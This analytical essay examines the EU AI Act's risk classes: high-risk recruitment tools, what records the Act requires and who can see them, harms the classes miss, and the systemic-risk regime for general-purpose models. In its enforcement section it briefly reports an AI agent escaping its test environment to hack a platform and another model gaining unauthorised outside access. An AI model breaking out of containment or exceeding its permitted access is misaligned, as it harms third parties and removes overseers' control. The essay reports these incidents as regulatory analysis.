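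The duties for recruitment tools were postponed from August 2026, though the tools were no safer then than when lawmakers put them on the high-risk list. Defenders of the delay can fairly answer that the tools are still on the list, so their classification has not changed. But a regulator that took the classification seriously would also want to know how many people the delay would harm. It could not learn that from the state of the standards or the competitiveness of European firms.

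On the whole, the Omnibus supports Paul's account. Three of the four changes in the table followed practical and economic concerns, and the fourth followed a scandal. But it is only one revision, and lawmakers made it before the high-risk duties had produced any records they could learn from.

Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for firms. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act's main faults are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that new deadlines fix neither. She welcomes the ban on intimate images because it addresses a specific, demonstrable problem, and wishes the rest of the Omnibus had done the same. The problems she cites include general standards that must suit both hospitals and police forces, and a shortage of notified bodies qualified under several laws at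 once. A firm that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still lack it in December 2027.

Most of these examples are about unclear or unfinished rules. They make a good case that the Act is hard to follow, but not that it regulates harmless systems. To show that, Raposo would need the same evidence about actual harms that the Commission's critics on the other side are asking for. Rights advocates should worry about her point that compliance will be inconsistent if only firms with many lawyers can follow the rules, and that inconsistent compliance may not protect anyone's rights very well.

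### Balancing, and the parts that can be measured

Gasiola and colleagues give the most developed reply to the claim that rights and risk are incompatible. They read the Act's classification as a balancing exercise in two steps. Lawmakers first weigh a system's potential harm to rights, health and safety against its purpose to determine the risk it would pose without any special rules. They then ask how far regulation would reduce that risk and what it would cost providers, deployers and regulators. Depending on the answer, they ban the system, impose requirements on it or accept the risk.

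This is close to what courts already do. When a newspaper publishes details of a politician's private life, a judge weighs free expression against privacy without treating either as worthless. Courts sometimes even put a price on a violation. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully sent to a country outside the EU.

Some parts of the balance can be measured. In the recruitment example, a tester can estimate that the tool wrongly rejects 30 of every 10,000 applicants because of their ethnic origin. The provider can estimate that better training data would reduce this to 10 and cost €200,000. These estimates don't measure how bad each rejection is. The €400 in compensation for a misplaced data record is not much help either, because it covers one person and one incident and is little guide to how discrimination affects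 a whole group.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity where money is an unsuitable measure, perhaps in four grades from low to very high. This is often possible, since most people would agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than a wrongly refused loan, and that both are worse than an irrelevant advertisement. But a ranking does not show how much worse one harm is than another, which matters when someone tries to combine severity with probability.

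Suppose system A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a very high harm, and system B has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a medium one. To multiply severity by probability, an official must give each severity grade a number. The table shows three ways to do this, all of which keep the grades in the same order.

| Numbers for low, medium, high and very high | Score of system A | Score of system B | Riskier system |
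|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| 1, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | A |

Three officials could agree completely about which harms are worse and still disagree about which system is riskier, because the result depends on the numbers they choose, and the ranking doesn't determine those numbers.

If officials sort systems by severity and consider probability only afterwards, they avoid some of this difficulty, because system A goes into the stricter group whichever numbers anyone prefers. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act already works this way. Its ban on live facial recognition by the police does not depend on how likely harm is in a particular case. The high-risk list likewise starts with uses that could do severe harm, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to do any. They add that when a system damages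 the core of a right, no purpose can outweigh the harm, which partly answers the rights-based critics.

Someone still has to decide which harms count as severe and where the core of a right begins. Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method is political, and they treat the high-risk list as a record of what the legislature considered most serious. If so, the list is not evidence that the legislature ranked those harms correctly.

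This account also fits almost any outcome. Whether lawmakers ban a system or allow it, one can say afterwards that they weighed its harm against its purpose and chose accordingly. Even the delay in the Omnibus fits, because missing standards make compliance more expensive. The account would be much more useful as a requirement for future decisions. If the Commission had to publish its estimates of harm, benefit and cost whenever it changed the list, outsiders could challenge a particular figure or weight.

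### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Whether listed systems do more harm than unlisted ones is a factual question, and the delay to the high-risk duties gives researchers time to study it. They could test listed products, such as recruitment and essay-marking software, and popular unlisted ones for errors and discrimination before the duties begin, then repeat the tests afterwards. If the listed products were no worse at the start, the list would look mainly political. If they were worse and then improved faster than the others, there would be good evidence for both the list and the duties.

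Researchers could also test whether people rank harms to rights consistently. They could give the same fifty descriptions of harm to separate panels of judges, engineers and people who have been subject to automated decisions, in several countries. Broad agreement would support the use of severity grades. If the panels ranked the harms very differently, the grades would mostly reflect who had chosen the panel, and the argument for letting standards committees set them would be weak.

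Outsiders need to see the Commission's reasons to judge whether it follows evidence. The next time it adds a use to the high-risk list or removes one, it could publish the incidents and studies it relied on and those it rejected. Outsiders would learn more about its method from a few decisions documented this way than from another analysis of the 2020 consultation.

People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it is ever right to accept 30 discriminatory rejections in order to prevent 200. But researchers can find out how many of the 30 people learned what had happened to them, how many complained, and how many got a remedy. If the answer is almost none, the rights-based critics have a strong case for changing the law, even if the high-risk list is accurate.

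## What the classes make visible and what they leave out

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can now keep its test results and error rates to itself. From December 2027 it will have to create records and show some of them to outsiders, because its product is in the high-risk class. Dean asks what a practice of government makes visible, and here the answer depends on who is looking, because an inspector will be able to see far more than a rejected applicant will.

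### Who can see the records

For the high-risk uses in Annex III, the Act provides for five main kinds of record, as the text marked up by Osborne Clarke shows.

| Record | Who produces it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | The provider | Authorities on request, and a notified body if one does the assessment |
| Logs | The system, automatically; the provider or deployer stores them | Whoever stores them, and authorities on request |
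| Entry in the EU database | The provider, and public bodies that use the system | The public, with exceptions such as policing and migration |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some banks and insurers | The authority; the public sees a summary if the deployer is a public body |
| Report of a serious incident | The provider | The authority |

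The technical file is the most detailed record and has the fewest readers. Instead of this file, an employer who buys the ranking tool gets the instructions for use, which state the tool's accuracy but need not include the tests behind the figures. For most uses, the provider must also put these instructions in the database, where an applicant could read the accuracy figures.

The applicant would first have to know which tool to look up. The database lists who makes a tool and the countries where it is sold, but private employers don't register that they use it. An applicant to a supermarket chain therefore depends on the chain to tell them it uses a high-risk system, and the Act doesn't clearly require the chain to name the product. Entries for police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a section closed to the public.

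Logs could show why the tool gave someone a low score, but the Act's minimum period for keeping them is only six months. A woman who learns a year later that no female applicant got an interview may find the logs no longer exist.

A fundamental-rights impact assessment describes which groups a system is likely to affect and what could go wrong for them. A town hall that uses software to rank applicants for office jobs must write one, but a supermarket chain doesn't have to, even if it uses the same software on 50,000 applicants a year.

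Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a tool that ranks job applicants should count. But someone has to notice the discrimination first. A rejected applicant sees only their own result, and the provider may never learn whom its customers hired. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

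National equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination, can obtain these records if they need them for their work. Under the Omnibus, they must now ask the authority that supervises the AI system, which gets the documents from the firm if necessary. This spares firms duplicate requests, but makes equality bodies depend on how quickly the authority acts.

### Three tools for the same job

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a trainee post, 50 of them from people with degrees from outside the EU. The company's software fails to recognise 20 of those degrees, and nobody interviews the applicants who hold them. The software could be any of three products.

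One is a program built to rank applicants, and it puts the 20 at the bottom of its list. Such programs are high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses a very similar product as an example. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that such a tool may be high-risk even if a human recruiter formally makes the decision. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the program profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as how well they would do the job.

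The company might instead have let a recruiter paste the CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten, and the chatbot might have wrongly reported that the 20 applicants had no degree. The chatbot's risk class depends largely on how its maker describes it. If the maker presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the chatbot would be high-risk. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a manager comparing candidates.

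If the maker does exclude recruitment everywhere, Article 25 may shift the provider's duties to the employer because the employer changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer would then have to test and document a product it did not build. The Omnibus spells out how the original maker must help a new provider, including with technical documents and access for testing. But if the maker has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, it doesn't owe this help, and the employer would be responsible for the chatbot without a right to the information it needs.

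It is unclear whether Article 25 applies to a recruiter who pastes some CVs into a chatbot. The recruiter has not obviously modified anything, and the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on the article. The existing draft guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Whatever the court decides, an authority would struggle to detect this use, because the recruiter's chat history may be the only trace of it.

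The third product only reformats CVs. It turns each one into a spreadsheet row and enters the 20 unfamiliar degrees as "other". The recruiter then filters the spreadsheet for graduates and never sees those applicants. The provider could probably claim the exemption, since the Commission's draft mentions converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory tasks, as long as the software doesn't judge the applicants.

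| Product | Class | Who has the provider's duties | Entry in the public database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking program | High-risk | Its maker | Full |
| Chatbot sold for any purpose | High-risk under the draft guidelines | Its maker | Full |
| Chatbot whose maker excludes recruitment | Probably high-risk once an employer adopts it for ranking | Probably the employer | Only if the employer makes one |
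| Reformatting tool | Exempt | No high-risk duties; its maker documents the exemption | Short |

The same 20 people lose their chance of an interview in every case. A ranking program can still go wrong in many more ways, which is a reason to treat the reformatting tool more leniently. But the exemption does not depend on how often a tool makes mistakes. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of its dangers, even though "certain risks might remain". The draft does say that providers must read the conditions narrowly and that an exempt tool must not materially influence the decision. An authority could use this against the reformatting tool once someone had discovered the 20 missing graduates. But the provider makes its assessment before the sale, when it may not know about the fault.

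The draft would also prevent a provider from gaining the exemption by splitting a ranking program into harmless-looking parts. The Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output influences a decision about a person, and would do the same for AI agents that work together on a high-risk task.

The profiling rule has an odd effect on tools that check hiring decisions. A tool that compares new decisions with past ones may be exempt, because it can reveal inconsistencies without deciding anything. But the draft gives an example of such a tool that is high-risk because it also evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics. An employer who wants to know whether one interviewer keeps rejecting older applicants may therefore need a tool that is subject to the full set of high-risk duties. This protects the interviewer, who is also a worker subject to automated judgement, but it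 makes one way of finding discrimination more expensive.

### What remains of registration for exempted tools

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not let providers exempt a listed system by judging for themselves that it was not truly high-risk. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung trace this exemption to the Council, which proposed it in December 2022. The Parliament kept the idea. Smuha and Yeung think it further weakened protection that was already limited.

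Registration was meant to make these judgements visible. In 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish it for exempted systems, but the European Parliament and Council kept it in a shorter form. Providers must still enter their name, the system's name and purpose, and the condition they rely on for the exemption. They no longer have to summarise why the condition applies or list the countries where the system is on sale.

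An outsider can therefore still find out that the maker of the reformatting tool has claimed an exemption, but can't read the reasons. The authority can request the full assessment, which must explain why the tool meets a condition for exemption and why it does not profile people. Leaving the reasons unpublished seems to save the provider little work, because it has to write that assessment anyway. Journalists and trade unions, however, lose the easiest way to spot a weak argument and report it to the authority.

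### Harms that leave no record

Outside the high-risk class, the Act requires hardly any records, so several kinds of harm can go unnoticed by the authorities that enforce it.

Small losses can add up. The Act sets no accuracy requirement for an airline's chatbot. Suppose it handles 5 million requests a year and wrongly tells 2% of the passengers that they can't get a €12 baggage fee refunded. Those 100,000 passengers lose €1.2 million in total. A credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses 100 people and costs each of them €1,000 causes €100,000 in losses, a twelfth as much, yet only the credit system is high-risk. This may be the right choice, because losing €1,000 can be a disaster for someone and losing €12 rarely is. But nobody has to count the €12 losses, so the total could become large enough to matter without anyone knowing.

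Some serious harms to individuals also fall outside the list because of how lawmakers worded it. In one of the European Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI for the money-laundering checks that the law requires. The system is not in the high-risk area of law enforcement, because the firm acts for itself and not for the police. A client whom the software wrongly flags may still lose their accountant and face an investigation. Credit scoring has a similar gap. Software that assesses someone for a personal loan is high-risk, but according to the draft, the credit rule does not cover a business owner whose own finances back a company loan.

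Military and national-security systems are a much larger omission. A system that searches recorded video for a suspect's face is high-risk when the police use it. If an intelligence service uses one solely for national security, the Act requires no technical file, log or database entry, even if a private contractor operates it. This exclusion has a legal basis, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, but it doesn't imply that the systems are safe. Smuha and Yeung report that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also pressed for more exceptions in this area, so the governments that would use these systems helped to exempt them.

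Other harms arise only when systems interact. If many applicants have a chatbot write their CVs, and the ranking program ranks CVs in that chatbot's style higher, people who write their own CVs get fewer interviews, although each product works as its maker intended. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the maker of the ranking program to monitor it after sale and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The maker of the chatbot has no matching duty if its product isn't high-risk, and neither firm can see the whole market. Banking supervisors had the same difficulty with the links between banks before 2007.

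### AI in law-making

Rangone and Megale argue in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* that a law that sorts uses into risk classes in advance will put some in the wrong class and will go out of date. The spread of large language models had already forced lawmakers to reopen the 2021 proposal. Rangone and Megale's main example of a missing risk is the use of AI to make laws and regulations, which is lawmakers' own work.

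A ministry might receive 40,000 comments on a draft fishing law and have a language model summarise them. If the model leaves out an objection that 300 small-boat owners raised, the minister may approve a rule that puts them out of business. The uses that Annex III lists under courts and democratic processes are helping judges and other people who settle disputes, and influencing elections and referendums, and the summary does neither. Most of the high-risk uses affect people through decisions about identified individuals, which the summary doesn't make either.

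This is a convincing case of under-inclusion, since an error in a law can affect far more people than an error in one hiring decision. It does not prove that summarising comments should be classed as high-risk, because officials also overlook objections when they read 40,000 comments themselves, and a parliament or a court may correct the result. The ministry could find out how serious the problem is by having people compare a random sample of the comments with the summary.

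Rangone and Megale doubt that lawmakers will replace the Act, so they propose remedies within the present system, namely codes of conduct and national rules on how public authorities use AI. National rules seem more promising because a government can order its own ministries to publish the summary alongside the comments, whereas a code of conduct would depend on the goodwill of the same officials who want to save time.

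### Whose harms count

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) gives a more political explanation of what the classes leave out. Before anyone can calculate a risk, someone has to decide which outcomes are bad and whose experience matters, and people make these decisions from their own position in society. Fry concludes that the Act's classes reflect conventional ideas about who is important and miss much of what marginalised groups experience.

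Fry supports the claim about judgement with research on food inspection. Inspectors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom applied the same EU rules, but they scored risk by very different methods and reached different results. Scientists largely agreed about which bacteria make people ill, but not about how to assess the risk from a particular food business, including which consumers to consider. If scores vary this much for something as well understood as food poisoning, they will probably vary more for AI.

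The examples of harms that the classes leave out come from a survey of research on algorithms. Speech recognition works less well for people who speak in certain ways, so they have to change how they talk to use it. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly returned pictures of Black women. One such search does little measurable damage to anyone, but the harm comes from the pattern, which may affect how employers see Black women as a group.

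The Act does not require anyone to look for these patterns outside the high-risk class. The Omnibus makes looking easier by allowing firms, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct serious bias in systems of any class. But the new article states that it creates no obligation to do so. A firm that suspects its speech software works poorly for speakers of a regional dialect may legally choose not to test it.

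Fry's broader claim is harder to defend, because Annex III covers software that judges many people with little power, including benefit claimants, asylum seekers, pupils, suspects and job applicants. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that the draft guidelines extend the employment rules to freelancers and platform workers. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to cause significant harm. Lawmakers who cared only about powerful groups would hardly have written these rules. The gap for company owners doesn't fit Fry's claim either, since they are not especially marginalised.

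A narrower version of the argument holds. The list protects people mainly when an institution makes a decision about them, such as refusing a visa or a job. It gives little protection against being misunderstood, stereotyped or badly served by a product that everyone uses. Those harms fall more heavily on minorities, whether or not lawmakers intended this.

The database further supports Fry's argument. The Act classes software that assesses asylum applications as high-risk, but the public can't see its entry, while anyone can look up a program that ranks applicants for office jobs. Asylum seekers have less power than almost anyone else affected by the listed systems, yet the systems used to assess them get less public scrutiny. Secrecy may sometimes be justified, for example if publishing how a border system works would help smugglers avoid it.

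Fry would need evidence about how lawmakers chose between particular harms to show that unequal influence caused these gaps. A simpler explanation is that stereotyping is hard to assign to a single product and purpose. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing harms that are equally easy to measure but affect different groups. If lawmakers consistently listed the harms that affect wealthier people and left out the others, Fry's explanation would be much stronger.

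### Other laws and the power to add uses

Defenders of the risk classes can reply that every rule has to select what it covers, since authorities can't check everything. Leaving a use of AI off the high-risk list also doesn't make the harm it causes legal.

Equality law covers all three recruitment products, because an employer may not discriminate by ethnic origin, whatever software it uses. The European Commission notes that the Court of Justice has applied this law even to employers' discriminatory statements about future employees when they had not begun recruiting. Data protection law lets the 20 rejected applicants ask what information the company holds about them, which could reveal the word "other" in the spreadsheet. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. Under them, people can claim compensation for injuries and damaged property without proving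 that the maker was careless, but they can't claim for discrimination alone.

These laws mostly help people who already suspect that something has gone wrong. An applicant who sues for discrimination has to present facts that suggest it before the employer must prove otherwise. A high-risk system's logs and test results could provide such facts. With the chatbot or the reformatting tool, the applicant has the same right to equal treatment but may have no evidence. The other laws also leave large gaps. EU data protection law doesn't apply to national security, and equality law and product liability offer little help to the 300 boat owners.

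Defenders can also point to the Commission's power under Article 7 to add uses within the eight areas. The Commission has to review the list every year, and the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months. When the Commission assesses a use, it must consider whether that use could affect many people or hit one group especially hard, so it has a reason under the Act to look at the harms Fry describes.

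The Commission had not added any uses to the list by May 2026, when its draft guidelines covered the same ones the legislature had listed in 2024. This is weak evidence that the power to add uses doesn't work, since there is little point in extending a list whose duties don't apply yet. The power will be easier to judge once the duties apply and authorities have incident reports and complaints to compare with the list.

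### Gaps that a longer list would not close

Some omissions could occur in any list and could be fixed with better entries. The Commission could probably use Article 7 to add loans backed by a company's owner, since credit is already in one of the eight areas. It might also be able to add AI in law-making, if it reads "democratic processes" broadly. If so, the problem Rangone and Megale identify depends partly on whether the Commission is willing to act. The airline chatbot is outside the eight areas, so adding it would take a new law. Covering national security would take more than a new law, because the treaties limit what EU lawmakers can do.

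Sorting systems by purpose also misses harms that don't stem from a system's purpose. The reformatting tool does harm because it makes a mistake, not because reformatting is dangerous. The refund chatbot matters because millions of people use it, and the preference for machine-written CVs arises from two products in combination. The Commission could add many more purposes to Annex III and still miss most of these harms, because a stated purpose doesn't show how often a system makes mistakes, how many people use it or what other systems are in use.

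*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the Act with the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Firms that follow that framework map a system's context, measure its risks and repeat both steps as conditions change. Such a firm could notice that a harmless-looking tool had begun to hide qualified applicants. But the framework is voluntary, and a law built on it would not give firms the early certainty that the Act's lists provide.

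EU law already has a partial alternative. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, whatever they say their products are for. This includes the largest image searches, so one of Fry's examples is better covered than it seems. Lawmakers could similarly require basic error records from any AI system above a certain number of users. The airline would have to count its wrong refunds, but it would not need the full technical file required for a high-risk system.

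A threshold based on users would not catch the reformatting tool if only a few employers bought it. To catch such tools, authorities could draw a random sample of exempted systems from the database each year and test them. They could give the reformatting tool 1,000 invented CVs with degrees from many countries and count how many it gets wrong. The classes would not have to change, but authorities would need enough staff to run the tests.

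## The systemic-risk class for general-purpose models

A large language model can write a poem, rank job applicants and look for flaws in a bank's software. It has no single purpose, so lawmakers couldn't classify it by purpose as they had classified recruitment tools. They instead created a separate class for the most capable models.

### How ChatGPT changed the Act

The Commission designed its 2021 proposal for AI systems with a particular use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on that proposal. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

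In June 2023 the Parliament adopted the first draft that took full account of general-purpose models. The Parliament wanted developers to deal with problems such as biased language early, whatever product a model ended up in. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged this position that autumn, and general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations. The two sides reached an agreement on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

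The compromise sets two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

### The definition and the ways into the class

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms that build products on a model and those firms' customers.

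Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore moves as those models improve, and a model that met it easily in 2024 may be far behind the leaders two years later.

To make this standard usable, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The threshold applies to the total number of operations in training, not to the speed of the computers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

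The provider can rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, a firm whose expensive training run went badly could show that the model does poorly on standard tests. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It then uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The annex has no rule for weighing one criterion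 against another.

### The threshold in numbers

Engineers estimate training computation as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The 6 is used because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and then about four more to correct the parameters.

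| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |

The last two models are the same size, but the second was trained on more text. It may be just slightly better, yet only its provider has the extra duties, unless the Commission decides otherwise.

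The count misses several things that make a model capable, including help from a larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and the smaller model's provider adds them to its training data. Writing them takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and training the smaller model on them takes about 4 × 10^23 more. The Act counts both, but the smaller model's total rises only from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.5 × 10^24. The smaller model could gain much of the larger model's skill and stay well below the threshold.

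The threshold also doesn't account for the time a finished model spends on each question. A model that works through a problem for ten minutes can do much better than one that answers at once, but the training total doesn't include the computation used to answer customers' questions. Better training methods weaken the threshold too. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the computation, matching the 400-billion-parameter model's abilities would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A second improvement of the same size would reduce that to 4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

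The threshold can also cover too many models. The legal scholar Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, cites an estimate that around 25 models had crossed it by 2025, and research showing that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a model that matched the leaders at 10^25 operations would have a sixteenth of their computation two years later. It would probably no longer be among "the most advanced" models, but the presumption would still apply to it. Because the definition changes as the leading models advance, a fixed threshold will match it less and less well unless the Commission keeps adjusting the threshold.

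### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of models in this class four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models; and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

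Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is only for providers in the systemic-risk class, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
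- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but may conclude that its model poses none.

For each risk, the provider sets its own tiers and decides which are acceptable. Suppose a provider writes three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model can explain flaws that a student could look up, a tier 2 model can break into a poorly defended company network without help, and a tier 3 model can break into a well-defended one. The provider might accept tier 2 as long as it filters requests and blocks suspicious users, and promise not to release a tier 3 model without much stronger safeguards. Under the Code, the provider must use tiers it can measure, leave a margin for error and justify its decision. But a rival that set the boundary of tier 3 higher could release a model with the same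 test results as one the first provider would hold back without those safeguards.

The provider describes its general method in a framework and its findings about each model in a report, and sends both to the AI Office. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories generally also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

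According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

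The European Commission considers the Code an adequate way to show compliance, and says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow it. This gives the Code considerable force, even though it is voluntary. The European Parliament's research service points out that the Code is still weaker than a harmonised standard, because only a standard gives a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

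### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as steps meant to escalate. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Office prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues before using them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

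The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the systemic-risk class got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

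Two incidents that summer had made these questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

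By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the real world does not clearly count as such testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, however, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be easier to make if the model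 was already on sale when the company tested it. If the lawyers are right, the class does not cover the period when a developer knows least about what its new model can do.

### Carey's argument that the class makes uncertainty permanent

Carey, of Stockholm University, objects to systemic risk as a legal category but does not want general-purpose AI models to go unregulated. Lawmakers did not know what harm these models would do, and Carey argues that they gave this lack of knowledge a legal name without reducing it.

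The argument begins with the lack of settled scientific knowledge about these models, since risk-based regulation needs experts who can say where the dangers lie. Officials and courts will have to decide which experts to believe, and the law may then preserve a view that scientists later abandon. Carey's example is EU fishing law, which regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because removing them harmed the genetic stock.

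The uncertainty also makes the rules hard to write. Detailed rules cannot adapt to surprises, while vague ones leave firms unsure what to expect. Carey thinks the Act has both faults, with a rigid number and an open definition. A provider that crosses the 10^25 threshold learns that its model is in the class but not which danger it should prevent. Carey borrows Luhmann's idea of an empty formula, which leaves every difficult decision open while giving the impression that something is happening.

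According to Carey, the Act leaves much of the work of making those decisions to the firms that create the risk. They evaluate their own models and took part in the consultations on the Code. Carey expects them to focus on dangers that engineers can measure, and notes that the Code's third draft listed risks to fundamental rights only as something to consider.

This part of the criticism is about half right for the final Code. A provider cannot ignore the four named risks, and the AI Office can challenge its conclusions. But the provider still chooses the tiers, and rights are still outside the compulsory list. The four risks are also a small selection. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a literature review by Risto Uuk and colleagues that predates the final Code, found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories range from loss of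 control to environmental damage and structural discrimination. A list of 13 would not necessarily be better, because a provider that has to study them all may not study any of them properly. But the review does show that choosing four was a decision about priorities, which the definition in Article 3(65) did not settle.

### When the model has duties and the system has none

Carey also distinguishes a model from a system. A model only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes a system when someone adds the parts people need to use it, such as a screen, a memory or access to email. The Act attaches systemic risk to the model, although people usually encounter the system.

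Suppose a firm with ten employees builds an office assistant on the 400-billion-parameter model. The firm lets the assistant read a customer's email, install software and make payments. This use is not in Annex III, so the assistant is ordinarily minimal risk. The model's provider has tested the model for cyberattacks, but the small firm, not the provider, chose to connect it to 2,000 companies' bank accounts. The firm has no duty to assess systemic risk.

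Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on the firm's own examples, would probably not change this. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than a firm of this size could run.

The gap is narrower than Carey suggests. Article 55 requires a model's provider to consider risks from the model's use as well as its development, so the provider should expect customers to build assistants that can make payments. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise both. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments on the Commission's draft rules for the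 Office's proceedings about AI systems. But supervision adds no new duties, so the Office has few requirements to enforce against a minimal-risk system.

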